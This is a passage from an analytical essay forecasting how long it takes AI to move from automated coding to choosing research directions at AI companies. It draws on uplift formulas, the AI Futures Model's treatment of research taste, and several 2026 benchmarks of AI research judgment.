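| Something that needs a scientific advance | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |

There might be no gap between when machines can do the coding and when they can choose the directions, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. A great engineer and a great scientist may plan their work and notice dead ends in the same way, and differ mainly in what they know. Skill at coding research projects might also carry over to choosing them.

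Otherwise the company would probably have to write new training tasks. A model could be trained to replicate papers or predict the results of experiments. A model with a training cutoff six months ago could be trained to name the research directions that have since succeeded. Many such tasks are hard to grade, but so is some of the coder's work, such as writing code that does what a scientist intended. The methods that solved that grading problem might work here too. The tasks could also be very expensive if they involve large teams of agents on projects that would take years of working time. Researchers would then have to make training cheaper first.

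The scientific obstacle might be that research requires learning from very few examples, or that existing methods can't train a model on tasks without clear right answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such a problem to take years but not decades to solve, judging by how many similar problems researchers solved in the past decade.

Overall, they give a 15% chance that there is no gap. If there is one, their median estimate of its length is 4 years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years.

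### From human-only years to calendar time

AI would speed up this work, and by more as it improved. Kokotajlo and Lifland put R&D uplift at 5 when the coder arrives and 25 when the superhuman AI researcher does. If the uplift rises geometrically from *a* to *b* as the work gets done, then *W* human-only years take

*W* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

The formula divides each small piece of the work by the uplift at that point and adds up the results. For 4 years of work and an uplift that rises from 5 to 25, it gives 4 × 0.16 / 1.61, or about 0.4 years.

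| R&D uplift during the gap | 1.5 human-only years | 4 human-only years | 10 human-only years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 |
| Stays at 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Rises from 1.9 to 25 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| Rises from 5 to 25 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1 |

The published median is 0.3 years, slightly less than 0.4, because it includes the 15% chance of no gap. That chance lowers the median from 4 human-only years to about 3.4, which the formula converts to 0.34. The formula also gives 0.96 years for the 90th percentile, compared with a published 0.95, so it reproduces the simulation well. Four forecasters from FutureSearch had a longer combined median of 0.55 years.

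The uplift at the start matters most because the work goes slowest then. If the uplift rises from 5 to 25, the first half of the work takes about 70% of the time. The example laboratory starts at 1.9, which almost doubles the wait to nine months, even if its uplift also reaches 25 by the end.

The uplift is unlikely to be constant, because that would mean AI gave no extra help until the day it matched the best researchers. In the rising case, the uplift is already 11 halfway through, and AI would have to be making many of the choices by then. People would therefore lose control of the directions gradually, starting well before the milestone.

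Five months is also not much longer than a single large training run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest current runs at three months or more. A company can discover a better training method in a week, but it still has to train a model with it. The AI Futures Project did not include this delay in its model until August 2026. Adding it lowered the model's probability of very fast progress after automated coding.

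### What human direction costs

The uplift to software progress is 5 with humans choosing the directions and 25 without them, so human direction makes software progress five times slower than it could be. If software accounts for half of AI progress, the overall pace would be multiplied by 3 instead of 13.

Kokotajlo and Lifland based the 25 mostly on two calculations, because they distrusted the 417 they got by multiplying separate gains. One calculation starts from their estimate that researchers working 30 times as fast on the same machines would make progress 7 times as fast. They multiplied this 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. They then roughly halved the result because copies of one system share blind spots, which gave 26, with a 90% range from 8 to 139.

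The other starts from Forethought's five interviews, in which the estimated overall speedup from fast AI copies of the existing staff was about 5. Doubling that to get software progress and multiplying by 2.5 for better researchers gave 24, with a range from 5 to 112.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two results agreed so closely. But both include the same factor of 2.5, so an error in it would move them together. Raising that factor from 1.25 to 5, the range they give for it, would move both results from about 13 to about 50.

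The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey Kokotajlo and Lifland ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best employee and one where everyone was as good as its median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version, with better experiment selection alone accounting for a factor of 3.25. A real company already has some excellent people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that replacing its actual staff with the best would bring half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of √6.25, or 2.5.

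A survey of eight friends is weak evidence for such an important number. Respondents may also mistake luck for taste, because a researcher who happened to back a successful idea will look like an excellent judge afterwards.

The survey still helps to separate two ways human direction slows research. If better experiment selection follows the same square-root rule, raising everyone's choices to the level of the best would speed up research by a factor of √3.25, or 1.8. The remaining factor of 2.8 in the fivefold difference would have to come mainly from AI researchers thinking faster and in greater numbers. A company could therefore gain by letting AI choose the directions well before it matched the company's best researchers.

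The rules for combining labour and compute give a similar estimate of how much human direction would slow the example laboratory. For copies of the whole staff that work 30 times as fast and are 30 times as numerous, Greenblatt's rule gave an R&D uplift of about 16, and Davidson's formula with a ceiling of 32 gave about 7. With humans choosing the directions, the two rules give 1.9 and 1.8. Human direction would therefore make the uplift about 8 times smaller under Greenblatt's rule and about 4 times smaller under Davidson's, before counting any improvement in taste.

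### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The second stage of the AI Futures Project's later model, which doesn't use the four possibilities, runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes fully automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment, and sets the median researcher at 1. It assumes taste is lognormally distributed, so each standard deviation multiplies it by the same amount. The December 2025 version set the top researcher, at the 99.9th percentile, at 3.7. That percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI's taste in the model rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute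 grows by a given factor.

AI replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across all positions after the replacements. Suppose the example laboratory had five researchers with tastes of 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.4 and 2.3, which average 1.2. An AI with a taste of 1 would replace the two weakest and raise the average by 12%. An AI with a taste of 2 would replace four of them and raise it by 72%. AI can therefore improve for some time with little effect on research, and then make a large difference quickly.

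Taste matters so much because it multiplies the value of every experiment. If the laboratory doubled its taste, its R&D uplift would double from 1.9 to 3.8. Doubling its coding uplift from 100 to 200 would raise R&D uplift only from 1.9 to 2.0, because experiments and human judgment already limit the pace of research.

The inputs changed in August 2026, after the forecasters had seen early results from a test of research taste by P-Zero Research.

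| Forecaster | Rate at which AI taste improves | Top researcher's taste (median = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Lifland, after | 2.3 | 4 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 |
| Kokotajlo (unchanged) | 3 | 4 |

The rates measure how many standard deviations AI moves up the scale for a fixed amount of progress. To move the same distance, AI needs 23% less growth in the logarithm of effective compute at Kokotajlo's rate than at Lifland's new one. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to arrive with the taste of a 25th-percentile researcher at a leading company. The top of the scale is about 3.8 standard deviations above that level.

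It isn't clear that standard deviations are a sensible unit for research taste. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have 45 times the median researcher's taste, and nobody knows whether ideas that good exist. The model does include limits that eventually flatten the curve. In a survey with 12 responses, a standard deviation made about as much difference near the top of the human range as over the whole upper half. This somewhat supports the second stage, which ends at the top of the human range, but not what comes afterwards.

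The model's use of average taste is a weaker assumption. Leading researchers often set directions for everyone else, so a company's taste may be much closer to that of its best researcher than to the average. If the researcher with a taste of 2.3 already chose for the whole company, an AI with a taste of 2 would add nothing. AI would then take over choosing directions later and more abruptly than the model predicts.

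Taste can also go out of date. Researchers learn what is worth trying from experiments on particular kinds of model, and some of those lessons stop applying when the methods change. An AI trained on every published paper would still have to learn from new results.

### Choosing experiments when there is a score

P-Zero Research's full results suggest that AI no longer lags behind people at one part of direction-setting. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model or expert could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI coder wrote and ran all the code on a single processor. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts became the human standard.

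The result is a *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 40 processor-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.4. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

The models' final scores, however, have doubled steadily every 14.6 months. The two trends can differ because later gains in score take much more computing. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the rest. A model that reaches only 90% in 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.25, while a model that reaches the full score in that time has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% higher score quadruples the multiplier. The three-month doubling time therefore doesn't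 mean that the models' ideas become twice as good every three months.

In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, assuming that it carries over to research at leading companies. The chance that improvements in taste alone could make progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually everything, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

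A more cautious conversion treats better choices as extra experiment compute. Under Greenblatt's rule, a multiplier of 2.3 speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.3^0.45, or 1.45, which would raise the example laboratory's R&D uplift from 1.9 to 2.8. This estimate may be too low, because the test measures time saved on one processor, and getting results sooner is worth more than extra processors. But it also assumes that all of the laboratory's research has a quick and reliable score.

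When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the rule, so the lower figure understates how well the model would compare with them under equal conditions. With only four problems, the drop could also be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

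Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the test can't show whether people are better than models at inventing. It also doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested a looser kind of judgment with records of its own researchers' work. It found 129 moments in sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. Anthropic showed its models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

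Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that the model had better judgment than they did. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model with those two success rates would beat the researchers overall only if they went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because all the models faced the same moments. It suggests that the models were quickly getting better at this kind of judgment, although the judge was also a Claude model.

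### Choosing what to study

The evidence is less favourable to AI when nobody supplies the question. In *rTaste* (October 2026), Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for small experiments that might open up further research. The models ranked their proposals, and another AI then tried to carry out every one.

The AI judges rated 194 of 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way, and about 5% of all the completed experiments opened a new direction. The model's top choice was also the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment the model wrote down first did about as well. The models could produce many worthwhile experiments, but there was little sign that they could tell which were best. Kanke had no human researchers do the same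 task, so the study can't show that people would choose better.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with people. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then made 92 pairs from the proposals with confident scores and clear differences. Other researchers would agree with the preferred proposal in a pair an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did little better than chance, although it roughly matched the experts in P-Zero, where it was given a problem and a score.

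Each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and a model that disagrees with the researchers might occasionally be right. Safety research is also harder to score than work on making models more capable. Even so, the contrast for Opus 5 is what one would expect if AI learns taste fastest where results are easy to check.

The single milestone may therefore combine two gaps. AI may already choose experiments within a well-defined problem as well as the experts at a laboratory, which makes the 15% chance of no gap look low for that part of the work. There is much less evidence that AI can choose the problems, and getting it to do so could still take the expensive training or scientific advance that Kokotajlo and Lifland feared.

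Kokotajlo expects research taste to be rising by the time coding is ten times faster. On his trend for coding uplift, coding reaches that speed about five months before the automated coder arrives. If he is right, a company would not spend long in the example laboratory's position, where all of the coding is automated but humans still choose all of the directions.

### When people keep only some of the choices

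Two papers from autumn 2026 consider whether AI progress could keep accelerating while people still did part of the research. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only humans can do put a ceiling on research output, however cheap and fast AI becomes at the rest. Progress can keep accelerating only if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough to raise that ceiling and AI becomes efficient enough to do the additional work.

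Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the task length AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people at the example laboratory still did half of the research, the ceiling would be 5.9 with Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61. One doubling would cut their share to 20% and raise the ceiling to about 60, although actual output would rise much less. The human share shrank fast enough in 85% of Tadepalli's simulations, but only 49% also had fast enough gains in efficiency. Slow efficiency gains were therefore a more common obstacle than the tasks left to people.

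These figures may overstate how soon AI could set research directions, because the model assumes that AI automates short tasks before long ones. Choosing between two experiments may take a researcher only ten minutes, so the model would place it among the first tasks AI automates, even though the choice may depend on years of experience.

Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that hard-to-automate tasks need not stop an acceleration if automation advances quickly enough. They describe the evidence as indirect, and note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow research. They also report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The rise was rapid, but high-level supervision includes much of the work of choosing directions, so one person may now direct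 far more work while still choosing what it is for. According to Kanke, when METR assessed four leading companies in early 2026, it saw no sign that any of them left its research agenda or its budget to agents.
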